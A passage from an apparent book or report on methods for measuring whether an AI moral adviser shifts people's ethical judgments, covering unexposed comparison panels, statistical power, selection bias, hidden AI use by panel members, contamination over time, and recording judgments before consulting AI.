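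The loosest arrangement lets AI raise considerations but not justify verdicts. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, bases a procedure for ethics committees on Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they test it. The procedure has four stages:

1. Text-analysis software maps the existing literature on a problem. An AI may help to interpret the results, which go into a short brief on conflicts of values and gaps in the debate.
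2. A small group of experts chooses a guiding moral principle, such as precaution. They then work with a language model to turn it into several candidate rules, each precise enough for people to check step by step.
3. A committee of different people debates the candidates without AI. It can adopt one, amend it or send them all back, and it records its reasons and any dissent under the members' names.
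4. The institution monitors what happens after it adopts a rule, and must revise or withdraw the rule if the results depart from the expectations that justified it.

Rivelli argues that a model's output can never justify a moral claim by itself, partly because a model trained on many conflicting moral theories has no basis for choosing among them until a person supplies one. His requirements can make people accountable for a decision without making them independent of AI, since a committee could meet them all even if its members had taken their whole moral outlook from AI. Such a committee would be of little use as a comparison group, but its approval could still add some evidence, as Goldman allows, if members answered objections that were not in the model's output.

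### Preparing the case files

Rivelli's committee meets without AI, but it chooses among rules that a language model helped write, and the model also helped identify their trade-offs. Every panel has a similar problem, because its members know a case only through its file.

Suppose the hospital sends the case of the elderly patient to a panel whose members have never used a chatbot, and a clerk uses the AI adviser to condense 200 pages of records into two. The summary opens with both patients' chances of survival and mentions the promise to the family in half a sentence, or leaves it out as irrelevant. The panel approves the transfer. The hospital now believes it has independent confirmation, although the adviser chose which facts the panel saw and how prominent they were. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

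Case selection can have the same effect. If the panel receives only the hospital cases that the adviser has labelled difficult, its members will never see the cases in which the adviser overlooked a moral problem. Drawing cases at random from the hospital's full records would avoid this.

The safest case files are written by people who do not use the adviser and who work from the original records. This is slow, and as AI takes over more record-keeping, the original records will also contain AI-written text. Where an institution cannot avoid AI drafting, it can measure the effect by giving half of the panel a human-written file and the other half an AI-written file on the same case, then comparing their judgments.

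The people who use the adviser should also judge the case from the human-written file, without AI help. Otherwise a difference between their judgments and the panel's could come from the different files or from advice on that one case. To measure the immediate effect of the advice, the hospital can run a separate comparison in which some users consult the adviser and others do not.

### Collecting the judgments and sizing the panel

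Members should answer alone, giving a rating, a verdict and their reasons before they talk to each other. Discussion might improve their answers, but it also makes their errors correlated. If discussion in groups of ten produces an error correlation of 0.05 within each group, the panel needs about 45% more members for the same precision.

How many members a panel needs depends on the size of the shift it has to detect. Suppose the panel and the comparison group each have n people, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation σ in both. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual 5% standard, an observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so that chance alone would produce a false alarm in one comparison out of 20. For the study to have 80% power, meaning that it detects a real shift four times out of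 five, the real shift must lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. A shift of d standard deviations therefore requires

dσ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Shift to detect (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.5 | 63 |

Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. A panel of 63 could detect differences as large as those Lyu and colleagues found after two weeks, but those differences were between people whose chatbots had argued for opposite theories. An ordinary adviser with a mild lean may well produce a smaller difference, so a panel of 392 is more prudent.

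A single ethics board is far too small for this test. If the hospital compared the board's nine members with a panel of 400, it could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.94 standard deviations or more. Enlarging the panel would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only nine board members. Reaching 392 users would take 44 boards of that size, or more if members of the same board tend to make similar errors. A panel therefore makes more sense for a hospital association, a health ministry or an AI developer than for one hospital.

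The institution should also decide beforehand which comparison it will rely on. If it tests 20 unrelated cases separately at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the adviser has changed nobody's mind. Averaging each person's ratings over a class of cases, such as all those that involve a promise, avoids most of these false alarms and reduces the noise in individual answers. But averaging can miss a shift that raises ratings in some cases and lowers them in others.

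### What a gap shows

A gap between two groups' judgments does not show which group is right, and moral cases rarely have a known answer that would settle the question.

A panel's moral judgments shouldn't be preferred just because the panel was kept away from AI advice. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% said they preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. If some of those doctors had used an adviser that argued for honesty, and the hospital had kept the rest away from it as a panel, the two groups' judgments would have differed widely. Nearly all doctors today would consider the panel's judgment wrong.

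Finding no gap is ambiguous too. The panel may be too small to detect one, or its members may have absorbed the adviser's views from other people. They may also share an old human bias with the AI, which no unexposed panel can reveal.

Selection can create a gap between non-users' and users' judgments even when AI has had no influence. People aged 65 and over make up about a third of non-users but only about a tenth of users, based on Pew's figures and the age structure of the US population. Suppose older people rate a broken promise 15 points worse than younger adults do on a 100-point scale, for reasons unrelated to AI. Non-users would then rate it about 3.5 points worse than users on average. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is d = 0.17, close to the shift that a panel of 392 is meant to detect.

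Weighting can correct for age. People under 30 make up about 13% of non-users but about 20% of all adults, so an analyst who wants the panel to represent all adults counts each member under 30 as about one and a half people and each member over 65 as about two-thirds of a person. Pew weights for many characteristics at once, including education, religion, party, region and how often people use the internet.

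Weighting reduces precision. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.6 points after weighting, while a simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 1.4. To make up for the same proportional loss, a panel of 392 would need more than 500 members.

Weighting also cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. The major reasons non-users in Pew's survey gave for not using chatbots included lack of interest (60%), concern about their personal information (54%) and distrust of the chatbots' accuracy (45%). People who guard their privacy or distrust machines may also think differently about patients' rights, even when they match users in age, education and party. An institution could ask both groups about privacy and trust and adjust for the answers. But if talking with AI has changed how users feel about privacy, this adjustment would remove part of the effect the panel is supposed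 to find.

Random assignment deals with selection more directly. The institution recruits people willing to be in either group, then randomly assigns half of them to give up AI for some months while the other half carries on as before. At the start, the two halves differ only by chance in age, temperament and everything else. People who agree to this may be unusual, but that is true of both halves.

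The drawback is that people in both halves were exposed to AI before the experiment began. The experiment can measure the effect of a few more months of AI use, or how much a few months without it undo, but it can't detect influence that had already become lasting. Selection bias can also return if heavy users drop out of the abstaining half because they miss their chatbots. The institution should therefore keep collecting judgments from people who break the rule, and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

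A panel of long-standing non-users and a randomized group of abstainers have different weaknesses, so an institution learns more from running both than from doubling the size of either. If both groups differ from AI users in the same direction, selection is a much less likely explanation for the difference.

Because a gap has so many possible causes, it should trigger an inquiry instead of a reversal of the users' verdicts. The hospital might decide in advance that a gap of d = 0.2 on any class of cases leads to a review, and that a gap of 0.5 suspends the adviser's recommendations on that class until the review is over. The reviewers would start by comparing the written reasons. If the panel often mentions promises and the board almost never does, they would investigate that difference.

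They could also show the adviser's arguments to some randomly chosen panel members and see whether those members move towards the board's view. If they do, the arguments probably caused the gap, though an argument can persuade people without being sound. Members who have read the arguments no longer count as unexposed on that question, so an institution can run this test only if it has panel members to spare.

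### Members who use AI in secret

A panel stays unexposed only if its members don't consult AI. Researchers who recruit paid participants online already have trouble with hidden AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) calls this "LLM pollution", after large language models (LLMs). It cites a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero of participants on the recruitment website Prolific. In the summer of 2024, about a third of them reported using LLMs to answer open-ended survey questions. Asking people not to use LLMs helps only partly. In another study the paper cites, up to 24% of online workers used one after researchers had explicitly told them not to.

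Rilla and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pollution. In partial mediation, participants use a model for part of the task, such as translating the question or polishing an answer. In full delegation, an AI agent reads the questions, clicks through the forms and writes the answers, with little or no human involvement. In spillover, people change their behaviour because AI exists, even if none is present. They may suspect that their partner in an experiment is a machine, carry over habits of language and thought from earlier conversations with a model, or come to see AI use as normal.

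A moral panel would be absurd if its members let AI answer for them, because the AI would be checking itself. Partial reliance on AI may be more common and harder to notice. A member might reach her own verdict, ask a chatbot to improve her explanation, and then revise the verdict to fit a consideration the chatbot added. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers written with AI were more uniform and hid differences between groups, which are what a panel is looking for.

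When panel members secretly use AI, the measured difference between the panel and open users is smaller than the true one. If 24% of members do this and their judgments shift as much as those of open users, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.15, and detecting it takes about 680 people per group instead of 392. If a third of members do it, detection takes almost 900 per group.

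The countermeasures work, but imperfectly. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues recorded that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Not all of them necessarily used AI, but some of the answers were obviously machine-written. For the main study, the researchers blocked copying and pasting and added two automated tests for bots. They also added a question in white text on a white background, which a person cannot see but a program that reads the whole page can. Still, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and about 1.6% (16 people) answered the invisible question. Only two of those 16 had received a suspicious score from automated testing, so the checks mostly flagged different participants. A few participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

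Other methods have similar limits. Researchers can present the instructions as pictures, but newer models can read them. Typing speed and mouse movements can reveal an agent until agents learn to imitate how people type and move the mouse. Reminders about the rules may make honest participants suspicious. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions, in which people give their answers aloud, the most reliable way to verify participants, but also much more expensive.

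These figures come from short paid tasks for strangers, in which people earn more by finishing faster. Members of a permanent panel, who know its purpose and perhaps meet its staff, may be more conscientious. But a panel asks for written reasons, and online participants turn to AI for that kind of answer. If the panel has no more than a few hundred members, supervised sessions in a room without phones seem feasible and would largely solve this part of the problem.

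A member's answers would not show whether she had consulted AI at home. She could talk to a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister and write an original answer for the panel two days later. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Such conversations easily turn to who is in the wrong. To find out about them, an institution has to rely on what members report or put monitoring software on their devices, which the many non-users who worry about their privacy would probably refuse. Members are more likely to report a lapse if the panel moves them to the comparison group and keeps paying them than if it expels them.

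### What a panel costs

The cost of a panel depends mostly on how much supervision the institution wants. Pew pays its respondents $5 to $15 per survey, so one round of online questions to 392 people would cost about $2,000 to $6,000 in incentives, plus staff and recruitment. That doesn't cover supervision, so the institution has to trust members to avoid AI advice.

Citizens' assemblies, which bring randomly chosen people together to study a public question, cost far more. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members, met over six weekends in 2020, and had a budget of about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members and cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. At these rates, 392 people would cost between £1.9 million and €14 million. Assemblies pay for expert speakers, moderators and long debates, which a panel doesn't need if its members only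 read files and answer alone. Assemblies do suggest that laypeople are willing to take on hard moral questions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 ordinary members, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017.

Sequestered juries are the nearest precedent for full isolation. The court houses jurors in a hotel and controls their phone calls, newspapers and television. In the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman in Florida, sequestering six jurors and their alternates for 22 nights cost about $33,000, or roughly $150 per person per night. Keeping 392 people this way would cost about $59,000 a night and more than $21 million a year.

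Hardship for members and skewed selection would be bigger obstacles to sequestering a panel than money. The jury in the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson was sequestered for 265 days, and the judge had dismissed ten jurors by the end. People who can leave their jobs and families for most of a year are not typical of the population, so stricter isolation would make the panel less representative. Sequestration might be worthwhile for a few days of judging, but few people would want to join a panel that was sequestered long-term, and its members' views might no longer resemble anyone else's.

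Panel members who stay at home still miss out on the benefits of AI. In Elon's survey, 49% of users said that a language model had played a role in managing a medical condition. Asked about their own critical thinking, 42% said that AI had improved it and 8% that AI had made it worse. These are users' impressions and may overstate the benefits, but abstainers could still lose out, and their losses will grow as AI gets better. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work. Such people could lose their jobs under a total ban, which would tilt the panel further towards retired people. An institution could allow medical and professional use, though this would make the panel less separate from AI, or it could pay members more.

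Avoiding AI advice also leaves a panel less informed. If AI users have learned that a treatment works better than doctors used to think, they may judge a case differently because they know more, even though their values haven't changed. Putting the relevant facts in everyone's file helps. Good moral arguments are harder to supply, because a file that included the best arguments the AI has found would expose the panel to the advice it is supposed to avoid. Members can read books and debate with each other, but if the AI has made a real moral discovery, they will be among the last to hear of it.

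Whoever chooses the panel's members, the cases and the size of gap that counts can largely determine the result. An AI developer that ran its own panel would have an interest in small gaps, and could get them without falsifying data by picking easy cases or recruiting too few people. A government might prefer members who share its views, and a rival company would profit from large gaps. Dividing the work would limit this power. A statistical office could draw the members by lot, people without access to the adviser could prepare the files, and the institution could publish the threshold and the method of analysis before anyone answers. If the members also received the results and could publish a dissent, the organizers would find it harder to hide a gap they disliked.

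## How long a panel stays unexposed

A panel can lose its independence even if no member breaks the rules. Some members leave, and their replacements come from a population that uses AI more every year. The members who stay still read text that AI helped to write and talk to people who take moral advice from chatbots. The panel's judgments may drift towards those of AI users until the two groups agree because AI has influenced both.

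### Members and recruits who start using AI

The direct route is the easiest to measure. In surveys by Gottfried and colleagues, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, so the rest of the population shrank from 67% to 51% in a year and a half. If non-users start using chatbots at a constant yearly rate λ, then

51 = 67 × e^(−1.5λ)

which gives a λ of about 0.18. At that rate, half of any group of non-users would become users in a little under four years.

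The true rate may be higher, because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever do. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and then stopped counts as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so asking the same question both times would probably have shown a steeper rise. Elon University's figures for weekly use imply a rate of about 0.25 and a half-life of less than three years.

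The remaining non-users may, however, be slower to start using chatbots. Only 5% of them told Pew they were highly likely to use one in the next 12 months, 16% said somewhat likely, and about two-thirds said unlikely. At a rate of 0.18, about 16% of them would become users within a year, which is equivalent to most of the 21% who consider it at all likely. If the most willing go first, the rate will fall and the pool of non-users will last longer, but the people left in it will be less typical of the public. Non-users already differ from the public in income as well as age. 59% of lower-income adults do not use chatbots, compared with 34% of upper-income adults.

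These figures describe people who are free to use AI. Panel members who have promised to avoid it, and whom the institution pays to do so, should be less likely to start using it. For a strict panel, the rate at which the general population starts using AI mainly affects how hard it is to find replacements.

### AI-written text on the web and in newspapers

People who avoid chatbots still read text that AI has written. Researchers estimate how much of it is online by running samples of web pages through detectors, programs that look for word choices and sentence patterns typical of AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for 5.1 million pages archived between January 2019 and August 2026. They measured how often each detector raised false alarms on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text online, and how much it missed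 in texts they knew AI had written. After correcting for both kinds of mistake, they estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the share of English pages written with AI at only 10% for July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%. Both teams used a detector called Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages it flagged without correcting for what it missed. They also seem to have set it more strictly, because it flagged about 1% of their pre-ChatGPT pages, compared with 4.5% of the pre-ChatGPT English pages in the other study. A stricter setting misses more AI text, which probably explains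 part of the gap.

The estimates for new pages are closer together. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although Pew Research Center could date only 10% to 15% of pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put the share at about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025.

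Counting pages exaggerates how much AI text people read, at least on ordinary websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest. Someone who followed links at random would spend more time on the higher-ranked sites and, judging by the tier figures, would find AI text on roughly 15% to 21% of pages. The study excludes most social media and all very short texts, so it doesn't measure how much AI writing people read in either.

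Much of this text also has nothing to do with morality, so it is unlikely to change anyone's moral views. But if AI text does influence its readers, it may push them in similar directions. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more alike in meaning than other pages and about twice as positive in tone. However, the similarity scores were low for both kinds of page (0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for others, where 1 would mean identical), and the researchers did not look at moral views.

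Newspapers are a more likely source of moral influence. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector labelled 9.1% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. It was also lower for articles on war, crime and religion (about 4% to 5%) than for articles on health (12%) or the weather (28%). But at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and only 0.7% of news articles. Newspapers print most of their moral arguments on their opinion pages, and many of the flagged pieces were by prominent guests such as senators.

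A panel member who wants to avoid such articles usually can't tell which they are. Of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues read, only seven disclosed the use of AI. Search engines label their AI summaries more clearly, but 10% of the adults in Pew's survey were not sure whether they ever read them. An institution would do better to give members a search engine without summaries than to rely on their memory of what they read. It could also suggest that members favor US government and university sites, where only about 6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with almost 30% on .com sites.

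### AI's favourite words in human speech

Second-hand influence is the hardest to observe, because nobody records which of a person's opinions came from a friend who had asked a chatbot. Researchers have looked for traces of it in vocabulary. In about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, argue that ChatGPT caused such a rise. They used a synthetic control, which estimates how a word's frequency would have continued without ChatGPT by combining other series that had moved like it before the release. In an interview, Worldcrunch's *Do You Speak ChatGPTese?*, the researchers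 said they had found the effect in business, educational and religious podcasts, but not in sports podcasts.

Academics often read their talks from scripts that AI may have written. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) therefore analyzes 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. Of these words, "surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the language was already changing in that direction.

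Even if AI did cause the rise, the podcasts are weak evidence that people pick up the words second-hand, because people who discuss technology for a living probably use chatbots themselves and may have picked up the words there. The same rise among people who have never used a chatbot would be better evidence.

The speech studies make it plausible that habits spread from AI into conversation within a few years, but they don't measure whether moral views spread too. A doctor who starts saying "delve" may still think what she always thought about broken promises, and she could adopt a chatbot's view of promises without using any new words.

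### How contamination weakens the comparison

The contamination share, c, is the fraction of AI's effect on moral views that the panel has already absorbed. If AI has moved its users' ratings by 10 points and the panel's by 4, then c is 0.4. In the simplest model, the panel absorbs what remains of the effect at a constant rate λ, so after t years

c(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

and c reaches one half after ln 2/λ years. When several routes operate independently, their rates add up.

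This example uses the direct rate of 0.18 from Pew's surveys and an invented indirect rate of 0.10 for AI-written text and conversation together, because nobody has measured the indirect rate. The total of 0.28 gives a half-life of about 2.5 years, and c is about 0.43 after two years.

Like secret AI use, contamination makes the measured gap smaller than the true one. If AI has shifted its users by d standard deviations, the measured difference is (1 − c)d, and the number of people needed to detect it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes 392 people per group with a fresh panel and about 1,200 after two years. In this model the factor equals e^(2λt), so the required number doubles every 15 months.

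| Direct rate | Indirect rate | Half-life in years | c after 2 years | People per group after 2 years | People per group after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 0.18 | 585 | 1,070 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.30 | 805 | 2,370 |
| 0.18 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.37 | 985 | 3,910 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 1,200 | 6,450 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.53 | 1,790 | 17,500 |

The top row describes a panel whose members all avoid chatbots. It still needs more people each year, but after five years it needs only about a sixth as many as a panel whose members adopt AI as fast as everyone else.

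The model's estimates are too pessimistic in assuming that everyone who starts using a chatbot immediately absorbs its full effect. However, the model also holds the indirect rate constant, which is too optimistic because the rate will probably rise as AI text spreads. If that rate grew in proportion to the share of web pages with AI text, and the share kept rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, c would reach about 0.47 after two years and the panel would need almost 1,400 people per group.

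An institution also can't make up for contamination indefinitely by recruiting more people. After five years at a rate of 0.28, a real shift of 0.2 standard deviations leaves a visible gap of only 0.05. A difference in age between users and non-users could easily produce a gap three times as large. With thousands of members, the hospital would measure the total gap very precisely but still not know whether AI caused any of it.

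How much a panel's contamination matters also depends on which error the institution is looking for. If a new version of the hospital's adviser starts to undervalue patients' privacy, nobody has absorbed that mistake yet, so even panel members who have picked up the old version's view of promises could reveal the mistake. An ageing panel therefore first loses its ability to detect old, widespread influences, which are also the ones the hospital's own staff are least likely to notice.

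### Fresh recruits and time away from AI

The obvious remedy is to replace members regularly. Suppose members serve for two years and new ones join at a steady pace. At the illustration's rates, c would be about 0.49 after five years instead of 0.75, and the panel would need about 1,500 people per group instead of 6,450. Rotation addresses only the direct route of exposure. It doesn't bring c back to zero, because new members have been reading AI text and talking to AI users like everyone else.

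The panel also has to recruit new members from a pool that may be shrinking. If non-users keep becoming users at a rate of 0.18 a year, non-users will fall from 51% of US adults in early 2026 to about 21% in early 2031. People who have refused chatbots for eight years probably differ from the public in more ways than people who have refused them for three. A panel that recruits only non-users would therefore slowly change in composition, and the hospital could mistake this for a change in moral views.

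Overlapping terms help with that problem. When newcomers and veterans judge the same cases, a difference between them suggests either that the veterans have drifted or that the newcomers are different kinds of people. The institution can then match the two groups on age, income and attitudes to technology, and see how much of the difference remains. This would also give it a rough estimate of its own panel's direct rate, which is more useful than one taken from a national poll.

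A panel could also recruit people who use AI and have them stop for a while before they serve. Medical researchers use a similar pause, called a washout, to let one drug leave a patient's body before they test another. A washout would open the panel to the half of the population that uses AI, including the younger and richer people whom a panel of non-users lacks.

No published experiment appears to have tested a washout period for moral judgments, so any choice of length is a guess. If the shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured kept fading as they did in the first two weeks, nine-tenths of the effect would disappear in 14 to 22 weeks. But fading may slow down or stop, and views formed over years of use may last longer than the effect of one session. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that even brief use of a language model can make people's ideas less varied and their later unaided work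 worse.

Some changes probably won't wash out at all. If a chatbot gave someone an argument that she found convincing, she will still know it after five months without AI, and she may have built other opinions on it. A washout might restore habits of attention, such as considering promises without being reminded, more easily than it reverses considered changes of mind. An institution could estimate how long a washout should last by recording users' judgments at the start and every month while they abstain. If their ratings move towards those of lifelong non-users and then level off, the washout should last roughly until that point.

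### Stricter isolation and isolated communities

An institution could instead recruit from communities that already live apart from AI, such as religious groups that reject the internet. Little AI influence reaches these communities by any of the three routes, so contamination should be slow and the panel might stay useful for decades.

But these communities differ from the public for many reasons besides AI. Suppose AI has shifted its users' judgments by 0.2 standard deviations. A panel of ordinary people with a c of 0.43 would show a gap of 0.11, and an isolated community with a c of 0.1 would show a gap of 0.18. If the community's religion and way of life add a difference of 0.3 in the same direction, the hospital would measure a gap of 0.48, most of it unrelated to AI. The hospital would measure a gap of 0.3 even if the adviser had influenced nobody.

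Stricter isolation makes a panel less representative, as it does with sequestered juries, because the people who accept it are unusual to begin with. Once isolated, they also miss new laws, medical discoveries, public scandals and the arguments that follow, all of which change other people's moral views for reasons that may have little to do with AI. After ten years of strict isolation, their judgments might be well preserved but reflect what the public thought ten years earlier.

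Comparing changes instead of levels removes some of the difference between the groups. If the hospital measures both groups now and again in three years, a fixed gap of 0.3 cancels out, and it can check whether the users' judgments have changed while the community's have not. This works only if both groups would have changed equally without AI. A community that avoids AI usually avoids television and social media too, so the comparison can't show which of them changed everyone else's judgments.

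People in a close community also learn their morals from the same parents, teachers and preachers, so their errors are correlated. At an error correlation of 0.05, 392 members provide only about as much information as 19 independent judges. Recruiting from many unrelated communities would help, but few such communities exist, and they may not want to serve as a standard of comparison.

Language can also separate people from AI text, though less completely. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 17% of web pages without any English, about half the share for English-only pages. The pattern was reversed in American newspapers, where Russell and colleagues found AI use in 31% of articles in other languages, most of them Spanish, and in 8% of articles in English.

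### People who grew up with AI

Rotation and washouts both assume that some people formed their moral views without AI. A child who learned to read in 2023 may have asked a chatbot about fairness before discussing it with a teacher. When she is old enough to serve on a panel, in the mid-2030s, she can stop using AI for as long as the institution requires, but she will have no moral outlook from before she used AI to return to.

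For people who grew up with AI, it is hard even to define the influence that the panel should measure. If an adult started using chatbots at 40, "what she would have judged without AI" means something close to what she judged at 39, but for someone who grew up with AI, it means what she would have thought after a different childhood. Researchers could compare her with people of the same age whose families or schools kept AI away from them, but those families would differ from others in the ways that isolated communities do. Schools could in principle assign AI tutors at random and track the pupils' moral views, but this would take years and need parents' consent.

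An institution could restrict its panel to people who were already adults when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. There will be enough of them for decades, and they grew up before ChatGPT, though they would also need to have avoided AI since then. But the youngest will be about 46 in 2050, and by then a difference between them and younger AI users could come from age, the period they grew up in, or AI. Judgments that people wrote down before they used AI avoid this problem because later exposure can't change them, though they can become outdated in other ways.

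## Recording a judgment before consulting AI

An institution can also collect judgments formed without AI from its own staff by having them write down what they think about each case before they see any advice. This is the human-first order. In the AI-first order, people see the AI's answer before they commit to their own.

For the hospital's ethics board, the procedure could have five steps:

1. A member reads the case file without using AI. People without access to the adviser should prepare the file, as they would for an unexposed panel.
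2. She writes down a verdict, a numerical rating, her reasons and how confident she is.
3. The institution fixes the record. A computer adds a timestamp and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone later changed a single letter. Somebody outside the board keeps a copy of the hash.
4. The member reads the adviser's report.
5. She gives a second judgment in a separate field, so that the first one stays as it was. If the two differ, she explains why. She may have learned a new fact, noticed a consideration she had overlooked, or come to weigh the same considerations differently, or she may simply trust the adviser.

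The record should include reasons because two people can reach the same verdict on different grounds. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used four AI replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas, one for each combination of two options and two conflicting values. One reply might advise a parent to turn down a promotion because children need a parent's time, and another because refusing now leaves room for a better offer. The 121 participants chose which kind of adviser they would consult. The most popular, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values for the option those values seemed to oppose. The study measured which advisers people preferred, not whether they changed their minds, but its replies illustrate the differences in reasoning that would be lost if only verdicts were recorded. A board member might still refuse to break the promise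 to the family after two years with the adviser, but only because she now fears a lawsuit.

A rating can also reveal influence that doesn't show up in a verdict. In Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people compared a photo of a criminal with three faces that a computer had supposedly matched to it. The researchers randomly assigned confidence scores to the faces. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the face with the highest confidence score at 4.2 and the face with the lowest at 3.2. Yet they were about equally likely to pick any of the three as the culprit.

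### Keeping evidence and resisting influence

A recorded judgment preserves evidence of what a person thought before the advice. Recording it may also make the person less likely to change their mind, but the record is useful even if it doesn't. In several of the moral-influence experiments, people gave first ratings and still changed their ratings later, even in the Japanese study, where an experimenter reminded them of their first answers.

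Research on whether the human-first order makes people more resistant began with tasks that have a correct answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", designing software so that people have to think before they can rely on it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the designs, in which people saw the AI's recommendation only on request, only after making their own decision, or only after a 30-second wait. These designs reduced over-reliance on AI but also lowered people's trust in it. In other early experiments with laypeople, answering first improved accuracy marginally or made no difference.

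*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early detailed test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then saw the assessment and could revise their answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who had answered first reported it in 65% of cases, compared with 71% for those who saw the AI's assessment from the start. With so few participants, this difference was significant only at the looser 10% level that the researchers had chosen. The reluctance to revise was much clearer, as the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers even though the AI was more accurate than they were. The researchers calculated that this was about 5% of the answers that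 had conflicted with the AI's.

Fogliato and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the answers with the majority view of at least ten other radiologists. The results below are for the clearest findings, where experts were least likely to disagree.

| Order | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first | 94% | 66% |
| AI-first | 96% | 62% |

Answering first preserved the radiologists' errors as well as their sound judgments. Taking these figures at face value, it raises accuracy by four percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The estimates are imprecise, especially for cases where the AI was wrong, but the same trade-off exists wherever people hold on to their first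 answers.

A hospital can't do this calculation for moral advice because it doesn't know how often its adviser is wrong. It might still accept lower average accuracy if it keeps a human board mainly to catch the adviser's rare but serious mistakes. However, the order mattered less when a finding was critical for the animal. The two groups reported 65% and 67% of the flagged critical findings, compared with 65% and 76% of the other flagged findings. The radiologists may have thought harder about critical findings whatever the order, and board members may do the same when deciding about a patient's life.

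A much larger analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), confirms that people tend to keep their first answers. It combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first answer conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Seeing someone switch therefore multiplies the odds that the AI was right by 34/20, or 1.7. This is weak evidence, but someone who switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong would provide none. Nobody could calculate this ratio without the first answers.

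The pattern also appears in shopping. According to *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries first. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their judgments after seeing a summary.

### How much time people have

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task that resembles reviewing an ethics file more than reading an X-ray does. Participants, 393 in all, received documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending a decision on a civic question. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a language model during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

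People who had the model from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, people who had begun on their own wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra time did little for those who had the model from the start. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so a board probably couldn't tell from its members' impressions whether early access was harming their work.

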